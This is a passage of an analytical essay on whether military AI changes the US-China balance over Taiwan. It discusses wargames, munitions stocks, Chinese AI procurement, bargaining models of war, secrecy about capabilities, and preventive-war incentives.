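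In *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, Shugart (2026) replies that Blair leaves out civilian shipping. China has modified ferries so that amphibious armoured vehicles can drive straight into the sea, and it has built floating bridges for unloading where there is no port. Shugart concludes that China may already have a credible path to success, though success is far from assured if the United States intervenes. Shugart's reading seems better, because Blair's evidence that an invasion would be very hard doesn't justify confidence that it would fail.

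### What the wargames assume

In the best-known public wargame on Taiwan, CSIS played out a Chinese invasion 24 times and published the results in 2023. The game, which Heginbotham helped design, was set in 2026. The invasion failed in most games, but losses were heavy. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers, 10 to 20 other large warships and several hundred aircraft, and about 3,200 of its troops died in three weeks. China lost around 138 major ships.

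AI hardly featured in these outcomes, which depended on Taiwan resisting and on American forces joining at once, operating from bases in Japan, and having plenty of long-range anti-ship missiles. China won when Taiwan fought alone. American forces ran out of their most useful anti-ship missile within about a week, and most of the aircraft they lost were destroyed on the ground by Chinese missiles.

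In *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (2025), Timothy Heath of RAND doubts that the Chinese military is ready for such a war, because he thinks it exists mainly to keep the Communist Party in power. Yet he also notes that Chinese forces frequently inflict heavy losses on American forces in simulations. War-gamers usually assume that both sides can operate their weapons competently, so the results may overstate China's strength if Heath is right.

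A Heritage Foundation (2026) game about nuclear escalation shows how much the starting assumptions matter. It began three weeks into a full-scale invasion, with Chinese troops already ashore, so it could not test whether they would get there. The American side had three carrier groups and an enlarged stock of long-range conventional missiles, which looks generous after the war with Iran.

### The missiles spent on Iran

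*The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China* (John, 2026) describes a congressional audit that found the United States used about $24 billion of major munitions in seven weeks of the war, and that replacing them could take up to four years. In May, *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (Park, 2026) said that using so many munitions had created a "window of vulnerability". By November, Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026) reported that some stocks were in good shape and a few were critically short.

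*The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that the Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and that President Trump reportedly called off another major attack on Iran in July because of a shortage of interceptors.

Paparo denies that the war has made China harder to deter. He argues that anti-ship missiles matter most in a fight over Taiwan and that the United States has kept nearly all of them. Altman found signs that American forces fired some at Iran, but not in large numbers. Paparo's argument is sound with regard to the invasion fleet, but less reassuring about the Japanese bases on which the defence relies, because the interceptors that protect them are among the weapons in short supply. As a commander, he also has an obvious reason not to reveal weakness.

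The table gives a rough judgement of how much AI has contributed to each part of the balance so far.

| Part of the balance | Whom it favours near Taiwan | AI's contribution so far |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles against bases and ships | China | Small, though better targeting would add to it |
| Distance and access to bases | China | None |
| Shipyards and munitions factories | China | Small |
| Submarines | United States | Small, though AI may help China to detect them |
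| Combat experience | United States | None |
| Drones | China in numbers | Moderate and growing |
| AI models and computing | United States | Direct, but armed forces have put little of it into weapons |

The United States has therefore lost much of its local edge, but AI explains very little of the loss. Even if it had led the world in every AI benchmark since 2014, it would still face the same missile threat, shipbuilding gap and munitions shortage. AI could still matter over the next ten years, but a government that treated slow AI adoption as the main cause of decline would probably neglect cheaper and more reliable remedies, such as stronger aircraft shelters.

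### How far has China got with AI?

China's official goal is "intelligentised warfare", in which weapons, intelligence and command all use AI. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* records that some Chinese theorists have seen it as a rare chance for "leapfrog development", or overtaking more advanced opponents in one jump.

Procurement requests give a more practical picture. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate them, then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

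In many of its requests, the Chinese military seeks AI to counter American strengths, including systems that can detect ships and submarines, interfere with satellite communications, and combine intelligence from many sources to locate targets. One request describes a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other requests are for software to help commanders make decisions, which Probasco and colleagues link to the Chinese leadership's lack of trust in its own officers' judgement.

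Most of the projects have small budgets, and many have deadlines of three to six months. This suggests that they are quick experiments and that the buyers probably expect some to fail. Probasco and colleagues don't know whether any of the systems worked or reached the troops. A long list of projects shows ambition, but it could equally come from a military that is adopting AI quickly or from one that still lacks most of what it wants.

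State-owned companies still win the most AI contracts from China's military, but newer suppliers appear to play a substantial role, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*. These suppliers give the military an alternative to its traditional contractors, which have struggled with this kind of technology. But many requests for bids exclude companies less than three years old, which keeps out some of the most inventive ones.

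*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals with military ties, along with speeches and news reports. The Chinese writers it covers hope that AI will shorten the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it, and speed up the supply of forces at the front. Units in several services already report using AI to manage warehouses, but Chinese officers are frank about the difficulties.

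The same literature describes a shortage of real-world data, especially for underwater and air combat, and commanders who don't understand AI well enough to question it. Officers worry about hidden flaws in software, false data planted by an enemy, and "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the options the system presents. Proposed remedies include simulated data and training courses. Wang and colleagues caution that academic journals may not reflect what units actually do.

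China's leaders see all this as catching up. Xi wants a "world-class" military by the middle of the century, and Wang and colleagues describe the most ambitious aim as matching or exceeding American capabilities by then. CSET's earlier study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, examined 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese defence experts described the obstacles in their way. Such admissions can be a way of asking for money, just as American warnings can. Still, they fit poorly with the picture of a confident China pulling away from a complacent United States. Xi may not hear the same complaints, since officers who falsify training records may also mislead their superiors about these problems.

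### American AI in the war with Iran

Unlike the Chinese military, the American military has used AI in a large war. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Jake Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, cites an intelligence official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude to the Maven targeting platform raised the number to 5,000.

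These gains are large, but they cover only one stage of the work. American forces hit about 340 targets a day in the war's first 38 days, so by that measure they could process targets about 15 times as fast as they struck them. Aircraft, munitions and the supply of targets worth hitting must have limited the rate of strikes. Faster processing may still have improved the choice of targets, and it would help more against an invasion fleet, because ships move and their recorded locations go out of date.

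The bombing did not stop Iran from hitting back. Scharre notes in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in 39 days, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and still tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz in June. He argues that drones and AI will not give the United States the kind of lead it once had in stealth and precision weapons. Iran kept firing even though it is much weaker than China, which suggests that faster targeting would have limits against China too.

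The US military has adopted AI fastest where the software fits into existing office work. Steckler lists eight kinds of barriers to further adoption, including technical limits, military culture, slow procurement and weak industry. To illustrate the problem, he notes that the Army took from 2013 to 2025 to replace a fitness test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. More seriously, the Army first tried pairing crewed helicopters with drones in Iraq in 2006 and has made little progress since.

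Poor data is a complaint in the United States as well as in China. The AI strategy claims two decades of combat data that no other military can match, but the manager of an Army AI project said in 2024 that its data were scattered, unlabelled and in "pretty tough shape". A naval official described warships that capture only tiny percentages of the data they produce.

Manufacturing is probably the hardest barrier to remove quickly. American companies could not mass-produce autonomous drones without replacements for Chinese components, and those replacements don't yet exist. Steckler expects a war with China to remove most of the bureaucratic obstacles, but factories take years to build, and a war over Taiwan might be decided in weeks. China is the world's largest maker of commercial drones and would already have the components, factories and workers.

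The Pentagon also depends on companies that may not accept its terms. The January strategy gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI. Anthropic objected, and by March its feud with the Pentagon was escalating. The Pentagon wanted the most capable models without the company's restrictions, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of domestic mass surveillance and of weapons that choose whom to kill on their own, according to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026).

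The dispute is weak evidence that the United States is losing its edge. Claude helped process targets in Iran during the same months, and other American companies sell comparable models. The dispute does show that private firms hold the American lead in models and that the armed forces have to negotiate for access. Some restrictions may help adoption. Steckler argues that soldiers will use AI widely only if they trust it, and that cutting testing and oversight could discourage them.

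### Taiwan's own slow start

Taiwan would have to hold out until help arrived, so its own adoption of military AI may matter as much as America's. It has excellent electronics companies but few military drones. DSET, a research institute in Taipei, estimated that Taiwan could build only 8,000 to 10,000 drones in 2024. The government's target is 180,000 a year by 2028, while Russia and Ukraine each build millions a year.

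In November 2025 Taiwan's President Lai Ching-te proposed about $40 billion in extra defence spending over eight years, partly for air defence and AI-assisted systems, but the opposition parties that control the legislature delayed it for months.

Taiwan needs longer-range drones, explosive boats and missiles, with enough autonomy to work through jamming. Culver considers many of the drones used in Ukraine irrelevant to Taiwan unless Chinese forces are already fighting on the island in large numbers, because most have too short a range to reach ships in the strait. The weapons Taiwan needs cost more and take longer to build, but progress on them would do more for deterrence than a better American chat model, because it would directly reduce China's chance of a quick win.

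### How much is a lead in AI models worth?

The United States has the strongest AI models and far more computing power than China. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The Chinese military has itself requested American-designed chips, which suggests that the chip shortage affects it too.

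That comparison covers two sites rather than two countries, and neither site belongs to an army. Computing power matters most for training advanced models and for running very large numbers of AI agents, for example to search for weaknesses in an enemy's networks. It matters much less for small drones, which either side can equip with AI navigation without a giant data centre. In Ukraine, a $300 guidance module can steer a drone to its target after jamming cuts the radio link. Steckler cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An army that needed five to ten drones for each one that got through would then need fewer than two.

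A lead in models also lasts only a short time, and slow adoption can erase it. Suppose an American company releases a useful model today and a Chinese company matches it in six months. If the American military takes 18 months to turn its model into something its units can use, and the Chinese military takes nine, Chinese units will have theirs in month 15, three months before American units.

These delays are invented, and nobody outside the Chinese military knows the real ones. The Pentagon's 30-day rule would keep the United States ahead in planning, intelligence and cyber work, where new software can replace old software overnight. It would help much less with weapons, because the best object-recognition models that fit on a drone perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions, and a unit also needs drones, training and tactics to use them.

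On present evidence, the United States probably leads in AI for targeting and staff work, while China is better equipped to mass-produce drones. Nobody has shown that either military is clearly ahead in AI overall. The American lead would matter most in a war that depended on analysing information and attacking networks. It might matter less than China's factories in a war of attrition fought with cheap machines.

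## Can rivals tell who is ahead?

If outside specialists can't say which military leads in AI, the American and Chinese governments may well disagree about it, because each knows things about its own forces that the other does not. This is a problem for the fourth link in the argument, which assumes that rivals will see a shift in the balance and act on it. They could miss a real shift, or act on one that never happened. Disagreement about who is stronger can also cause a war by itself.

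### When both sides expect to win

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each, and each puts its own chance of winning a war at 65 per cent. They can't both be right, because their chances must add up to 100 per cent, not 130. If war would inflict losses worth 10 on each side, whoever wins, each expects 65 − 10 = 55 from fighting and will accept nothing less in a settlement. Together they demand 110 but have only 100 to divide, so there is no bargaining range.

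A more destructive war would make a settlement possible again. If each side expected to lose 20 by fighting, each would settle for 45, which leaves 10 to bargain over. Their combined losses from fighting must exceed 30, the amount by which the two estimates overshoot. In general, if the prize is worth *V* and the two sides put their own chances of winning at *a* and *b*, both prefer some settlement to war only if their combined losses from fighting exceed (*a* + *b* − 1)*V*.

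| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Combined costs needed for a settlement (prize worth 100) |
|---|---|
| 50% | Any cost at all |
| 55% | More than 10 |
| 65% | More than 30 |
| 80% | More than 60 |

A war over Taiwan would be so destructive that rivals could probably disagree a good deal about who is ahead without going to war. But the more a government wants Taiwan, the less the prospect of those losses would deter it.

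Fearon gives three reasons why governments might disagree about the odds. Emotion or nationalism may distort their judgement, the problem may be too complex for analysts to agree on, or each side may have private information about its forces and plans. He counts only the last as fully rational, since two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate. With AI, complexity may matter as much as private information, because militaries have so little experience of how AI affects a major war.

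Private information doesn't explain a war by itself, because both sides would gain from sharing it to avoid fighting. They don't share it because each also wants good terms in any settlement. A weak state has reason to exaggerate its strength, so nobody believes a strong state that simply says it is strong. A strong state may also want to hide the capabilities it plans to use.

Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50 per cent if it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" means 90 per cent, the two estimates add up to 140 per cent, and there was room for a deal only if the two sides' combined costs of fighting exceeded 40 per cent of the value of what was in dispute. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It repeatedly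 offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia turned them down because it didn't think Japan would dare to attack. Japan could not easily correct the mistake, since Russia would have dismissed boasts about its strength, and a convincing explanation of how it could win would have given away its plan.

### Would rational governments really fight over this?

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that mutual optimism, in which each side is confident of its chances in a war, cannot cause war between rational governments if war requires both sides to prefer it to a settlement. An opponent that is ready to fight may know something the other side does not, so a rational government should lower its estimate of its own chances.

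Slantchev and Tarar reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that this set-up lets one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In their own model, war results from a gamble over how much to concede. As an invented example, suppose a defender doesn't know whether the attacker's military AI works. If it works, the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100; if not, the chance is 30 per cent. War costs each side 10. An attacker with working AI will therefore settle for 50, and one without it for 20.

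The defender can be sure of peace if it offers 50, which leaves it with 50. Offering 20 leaves it with 80 if the AI doesn't work, but if the AI does work, the low offer leads to a war worth only 40 − 10 = 30 to the defender. If the two cases are equally likely, the low offer is worth 55 on average, so the defender makes it and accepts a 50 per cent risk of war. It would switch to the safe offer only if it thought the AI more than 60 per cent likely to work, or if war were more damaging. If each side lost 20 in a war instead of 10, the safe offer would be worth 60 to the defender and the low one 55.

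In Slantchev and Tarar's model, a pessimistic defender concedes enough to keep the peace, so war requires optimism on both sides. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reply that this doesn't hold in general, because war can occur without mutual optimism, and mutual optimism doesn't always lead to war. The disagreement is partly about what counts as optimism. Slantchev and Tarar seem right on the practical point that a government can rationally risk war when it doesn't know how strong its opponent is.

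### Why AI is hard to assess

Counting ships and missiles gave rivals some shared basis for judging relative strength, though it never settled who would win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI provides a much weaker basis because it is hard to count and assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect governments to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power and warn that two sides might go to war, each thinking its chances were good.

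*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that analysts can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but can't easily tell which algorithms it runs. The post suggests that spies inside a rival's leading AI project could close much of that gap. Even a stolen model might not show how capable the rival is. Pruet and colleagues note that models can do many tasks only when given a lot of computing time, so a spy would also need to know how much computing the owner meant to use.

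Peacetime tests are a poor guide to battlefield performance. The networks that AI models have broken into had nobody defending them, and object-recognition software gets worse when engineers shrink it to fit on a drone. The enemy will also interfere with these systems. Defense One (2025) describes a Chinese plan to attack an opponent's military AI through its data, algorithms and computing power at once. American commanders can't know how well their systems would withstand methods that China has kept secret, and Chinese commanders face the same uncertainty about secret American methods.

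New models also arrive so quickly that intelligence estimates go out of date. Drones are similarly hard to assess. Bowers and Hiim (2026), two Norwegian defence scholars, observe that drone designs change fast and that a country's wartime output may differ greatly from its peacetime output. They suggest studying operational concepts instead, the documents in which armed forces set out how they intend to fight. These show that both countries are preparing to fight each other and are putting particular effort into intelligence, command and long-range strikes. But Bowers and Hiim accept that such documents can't show who would win.

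Cyber intrusions can even mislead a government about its own forces. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already compromised its systems. Suppose Chinese hackers had secretly broken into the networks that manage American supply shipments across the Pacific. American planners who didn't know about the breach might put their chance of winning at 60 per cent, while Chinese planners who were counting on it also put theirs at 60 per cent. The Chinese planners could be overconfident too, because a routine software update might already have locked the hackers out.

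The difficulty of judging a rival's AI affects only part of the military balance. Both governments can watch missiles, ships, shipyards and air bases from space. AI would have to matter much more to the outcome of a war before this difficulty made the whole balance impossible to judge.

### The disclosure problem

A government could correct a rival's underestimate by revealing its capabilities, but Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, explain that it often prefers not to because some capabilities depend on secrecy. A tank, by contrast, still works after the enemy has learned about it. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring revealed it, the Soviet Union found countermeasures, and the United States took years to recover some of the ability.

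Green and Long advise governments to conceal a capability if it is irreplaceable and easy to counter, and to reveal it if other capabilities could replace it and the rival will be slow to respond. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command. Washington never hinted at the programme to Moscow, apparently because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic. Other sources could supply similar intelligence, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications soon.

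By this test, a large fleet of autonomous drones is worth showing off, because an opponent can't defeat it by knowing that it exists. A flaw that AI has found in an enemy's command network is worth hiding, because the enemy may be able to remove it with one software patch. The most powerful AI capabilities may therefore deter least. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary behind the third offset, described the Pentagon's policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

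If the United States has a real lead in AI but hides the most useful parts of it, Chinese leaders will judge the military balance over Taiwan mainly by what they can see. The visible trend in missiles and ships favours China. They might then start, and lose, a war that they would have avoided with better information.

Wilner, Babb and Davis (2021), in *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence*, found the same dilemma in interviews with security officials and researchers. One interviewee said nuclear deterrence worked because everyone knew what a nuclear explosion looked like. Wilner and colleagues called for an AI equivalent of an open nuclear test, one that would prove a capability without giving it away.

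Public tests can show some of what AI models can do without exposing flaws in real military systems. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, reported that an American model had broken into its hardest test network in every attempt. The war with Iran also showed how fast American forces could process targets. But Chinese leaders cannot tell from either whether the United States could disrupt an invasion of Taiwan.

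A state can also reveal what a capability does but lie about how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. But rivals know about such tricks and may suspect that an impressive AI demonstration is itself a deception. They may also read it as a sign of weakness. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* lists making up for battlefield weakness among the reasons states reveal secret capabilities during a crisis.

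### AI advice built on filtered reports

Leaders can also misjudge the odds when their own side gives them bad information. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in March 2025, describes how this could happen in China. Chinese officers are reluctant to contradict their superiors, so reports become more favourable as they move up the chain of command. Planning software trained on those reports will also overrate Chinese forces. The institute thinks the danger is greater because China uses simulation as a substitute for combat experience.

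A fairly small distortion in reports could make war look worthwhile. In the earlier example of a gamble on quick victory, it would be enough to report a 40 per cent chance of success when the true chance was 25 per cent. A figure from a computer may also look more objective than an officer's opinion.

*The Prompt War* (2025) asked AI models whether to back a military intervention while varying seven facts about it. The two strongest influences on their answers were domestic support and the chance of victory (set at either 70 per cent or more or 30 per cent or less), both of which subordinates have good reason to exaggerate.

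Still, the institute offers no example of an AI tool misleading Chinese commanders. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations, but that doesn't show that anyone near Xi relies on them. Defense One reports that Chinese leaders train their staff to spot the machines' errors, which suggests they don't trust the machines blindly. AI might even help a suspicious leader get around the filter, for example by comparing the training units claim to have done with the fuel they used.

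The United States has had the same problem. During the Vietnam War, American advisers filed monthly reports on the security of thousands of hamlets, and a computer turned them into national totals. The advisers were often under pressure to show progress, and the totals tended to overstate how well the war was going. Today the Pentagon wants to adopt AI quickly, which gives officers and contractors a reason to report that it works. Congress, the press and rival services make bad news harder to hide in Washington than in Beijing, so the risk is probably smaller in the United States.

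People may also defer too readily to a machine, a tendency known as automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) treats it as a prominent concern for both civilians and soldiers, and notes that little behavioural research exists on it in military settings.

### Could AI reduce misjudgement, or make leaders more cautious?

Better analysis might bring the two sides' estimates closer together. Pruet and colleagues report that AI can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts. Rendall and colleagues accept that advanced AI might be less subject to the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions. Lonergan points out that the benefit depends on reliable algorithms and data without too much bias.

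Forecasting a great-power war is harder than forecasting an election because there are so few past cases to learn from. If better intelligence gives both governments the same facts, they should disagree less. If only one government learns them, they may disagree more, as in 1904, when Japan had superior intelligence but Russia remained as confident as before. The LessWrong post concedes that openness about AI could also backfire if a government learned something frightening about its rival.

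In the simple model, uncertainty alone does not make leaders cautious, though it is often said to. A leader who puts the chance of victory at 60 per cent expects the same from a war as one who thinks it could be anything from 40 to 80 per cent but averages 60. Caution has to come from something else, such as a dislike of unknown odds or a hope that waiting will make them clearer.

Fearon offers a better reason for restraint, which is that some technologies make total victory and total defeat both more likely, and a stalemate less likely. Governments that care most about survival will find such a war less attractive than one likely to end in a small border change, so they will accept a wider range of settlements. An AI cyberattack could have this effect if it might either paralyse an enemy's whole command system or fail completely and leave the attacker exposed.

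Hidden capabilities can also make both sides pessimistic. If each fears the other's secret weapons and puts its own chance of winning at 40 per cent, their estimates add up to 80, which leaves more room for a deal than if they agreed on the odds. Chinese officers who complain about poor data and American officials who warn of decline sound more like these pessimists than like the confident governments in the 65 per cent example, but they may tell their leaders something different in private.

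### What experiments and wargames have found

No published experiment or wargame from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how a rival's AI capabilities change leaders' estimates of their chances in a war, or their willingness to start one. The nearest test is a crisis game played in early 2023 for CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* by 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security. They led a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power. Only one of the two groups knew how far that rival had adopted AI, and everything else was the same.

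In the opening round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60 per cent of players in each group combined several kinds of response. But the group that lacked information on the rival's AI emphasized diplomacy more in its discussions, because its members wanted to clear up the uncertainty.

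This is mildly reassuring but weak evidence. With about 15 people in each group, the game could have detected only a very large effect, such as an option chosen by a quarter of one group and three-quarters of the other. The players were also defending an ally, while the argument about a lost edge concerns an attacker deciding whether AI makes an invasion worth trying. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used 580 players to study cyber weapons in nuclear crises, so a larger test is feasible.

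*Algorithms and Influence* comes closer to measuring willingness to fight. In two survey experiments, American national security experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. If Chinese officials react the same way, AI advice might restrain them even when it is too optimistic. But the experts also thought that if a rival killed American troops by accident, retaliation was more deserved when an AI-enabled weapon was involved than when only human operators were.

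Recent wargames have mostly tested AI as the decision-maker. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put AI models in charge of fictional states in nuclear crises, and *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) did much the same with two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. Such games may help predict the advice leaders will get from AI, but they can't show whether a human leader who believed a rival had fallen behind in AI would be more willing to attack it.

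## Could fear of falling behind lead a state to strike first?

A government that expects its country to fall behind may feel it has to attack before it is too late. It could start such a preventive war even with poor odds of winning, as long as it expects the odds to be worse in a few years.

### Why the rising state's promises may not help

The rising state usually wants to avoid such a war, because it will be stronger later. It can promise to treat the declining state generously, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it has the upper hand. This is Fearon's commitment problem. Fearon pointed out that the declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the settlement it will have to accept once it is weaker.

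The rising state can also make a large concession now, and a simple model shows when that is enough. Two states dispute something that gives its holder 1 unit of value every year. Let *d* be the weight that the declining state puts on next year's value compared with this year's. If *d* is 0.9, holding the prize for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The declining state has a chance *p* of winning a war this year and a lower chance *q* from next year on. The winner keeps the prize for good, and the war costs the declining state *c*, once. Fighting now is worth

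*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*

If the state waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the rival will concede only enough to prevent a war, which is whatever the declining state could expect from fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + *d*[*q*/(1 − *d*) − *c*]

Multiplying both expressions by 1 − *d* and rearranging shows that the state fights now if

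*p* − *dq* > (1 − *d*)[1 + (1 − *d*)*c*]

The table applies this to a state with a 60 per cent chance of winning today.

| Chance of winning from next year | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Does it fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 4.6 | Yes |
| 55% | 1 | 5 | 5.05 | No |
| 50% or 55% | 10 | −4 | 1 | No |

In the first row, even holding the whole prize for a year does not make up for what the state will lose later. In the last row, the state's losses from war would equal the value of the prize, so it would rather hold the prize for a year and then give it up without a fight.

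The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the chance of winning falls from 60 to 50 per cent by two points a year, a state facing a war cost of 1 never has reason to fight, because the rival can concede enough each year to cover that year's loss. Limits on concessions make war more likely. If domestic politics stops the rival from offering more than half the prize this year, waiting in the second row is worth only 4.55, and the smaller fall also leads to war.

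### Have preventive motives caused many wars?

The political scientist Dale Copeland made the fullest historical case that fear of falling behind has led states to strike first, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He argued that major wars usually begin when the leading military power expects a deep and unavoidable decline. A state with a superb army but a smaller population and economy than its rival is especially dangerous, because it can see that its lead will not last. When there are several great powers, only a state much stronger than each of the others will take the risk, since it may have to fight them all. A state may attack even if it is only as strong as its rival when there are just two great powers. The United States and China are closer to the two-power case.

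Copeland's central case is Germany in 1914. Russia had begun an army programme that it expected to finish in 1917, and that spring Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, urged the foreign secretary to bring about a war while Germany could still win it. Copeland sees similar fears of Soviet growth behind Germany's wars from 1939. Japan in 1941 also fits his argument. Its naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American tonnage that year to about 30 per cent by 1944.

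Many historians reject Copeland's claim that the German chancellor deliberately steered Europe into war in 1914. They think German leaders accepted a high risk of a general war but hoped Russia would back down. Hitler wanted conquest anyway, so fear of decline explains the timing of his attack in 1939 better than it explains his decision to go to war.

Germany had also passed up a better opportunity in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was facing a revolution. Copeland can reply that Germany was still growing stronger and had reason to wait. But Richard Ned Lebow concluded in a 1984 article that states seldom take such opportunities. Britain accepted the rise of the United States around 1900. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and knew that the Soviets were trying to build them. The Soviet Union did not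 start a war to stop its own decline in the 1980s.

Preventive motives are also easy to find in hindsight, because relative power is always changing and in almost any war one side had some reason to expect decline. Such motives probably contributed to a few of the worst wars in history, but a state's decline is not a good predictor of whether it will attack. Preventive motives are still at least as well supported as the opportunistic gamble, since Mazarr and colleagues found that desperation was the more common motive in the cases they studied.

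### Windows of opportunity over Taiwan

China may now have a window of opportunity, a period in which its chances in a war are better than they will be later. The United States could need up to four years to replace the munitions it used against Iran, and Taiwan does not expect to reach its target for drone production until 2028. If Chinese leaders expected these efforts to succeed and American forces to make good use of AI, they would have a reason to act first. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley made a broader version of this argument in *Danger Zone* (2022), suggesting that slowing growth and an ageing population could push China into taking risks this decade.

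China's plans suggest more patience. Xi wants a world-class military by mid-century, and Chinese shipyards are adding submarines while much of the American fleet ages. A government that expects to grow stronger does better by waiting. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most accounts, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching and view competition over AI as gradual.

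The United States might also prefer a confrontation now to one with a larger Chinese navy in 2035. But it wants to preserve the present arrangement over Taiwan, so a preventive war would bring about the disaster it hopes to avoid. A more plausible danger is that American leaders would compromise less in a crisis because they expected to be weaker in the next one.

AI adds only modestly to these pressures if it changes conventional strength over many years, as armies buy drones and retrain their staffs. Cyber advantages can disappear much faster. A state with secret access to its enemy's supply networks could lose it to a software update at any time, and a lead in AI hacking may last only months. These advantages are small and seem unlikely to cause a war by themselves, but the fear of losing them could make a government that was already close to attacking unwilling to delay.

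### A sudden jump in power

The more alarming version of the argument concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. The first state to have it might be able to disarm its rivals or dictate terms to them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* treats this as a commitment problem. A rival could accept another country's superintelligence, and might even gain from it, if that country could guarantee not to use it to dominate others. Because no country can give that guarantee, attacking before it has superintelligence may look rational.

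Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this to criticise those who want the United States to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. If both assumptions hold, they argue, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might strike data centres and chip factories before it was finished. Those states might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the fighting limited.

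Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such a war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might keep the project secret, but they doubt that it could hide the energy use, construction and supply chains. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but the race would then have to be very close, leaving no time for safety. Spying creates a related dilemma, because the United States gains little from its effort if China can steal the results, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

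The prospect of subjugation changes the earlier calculation, because a state that waits could lose much more than the prize. Suppose a state values securing the prize at 10 and being subjugated at −20. If it waits, it can hold the prize for one more year, after which it expects its rival to subjugate it. If it attacks, success secures the prize and failure also ends in subjugation.

| What the state believes | Value of attacking | Value of waiting |
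|---|---|---|
| The attack has a 60% chance of success and costs 10 | −12 | −17 |
| The same, but the attack costs 20 because of retaliation | −22 | −17 |
| The same as the first row, but with a 30% chance of success | −21 | −17 |
| The same as the first row, but subjugation is only 25% likely | −6 | −3.5 |

The state attacks only in the first row. With the other figures in that row unchanged, it would no longer attack if the likelihood of subjugation fell to 50 per cent, the chance of success fell to about 43 per cent, or the cost rose to 15.

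### Mutual sabotage

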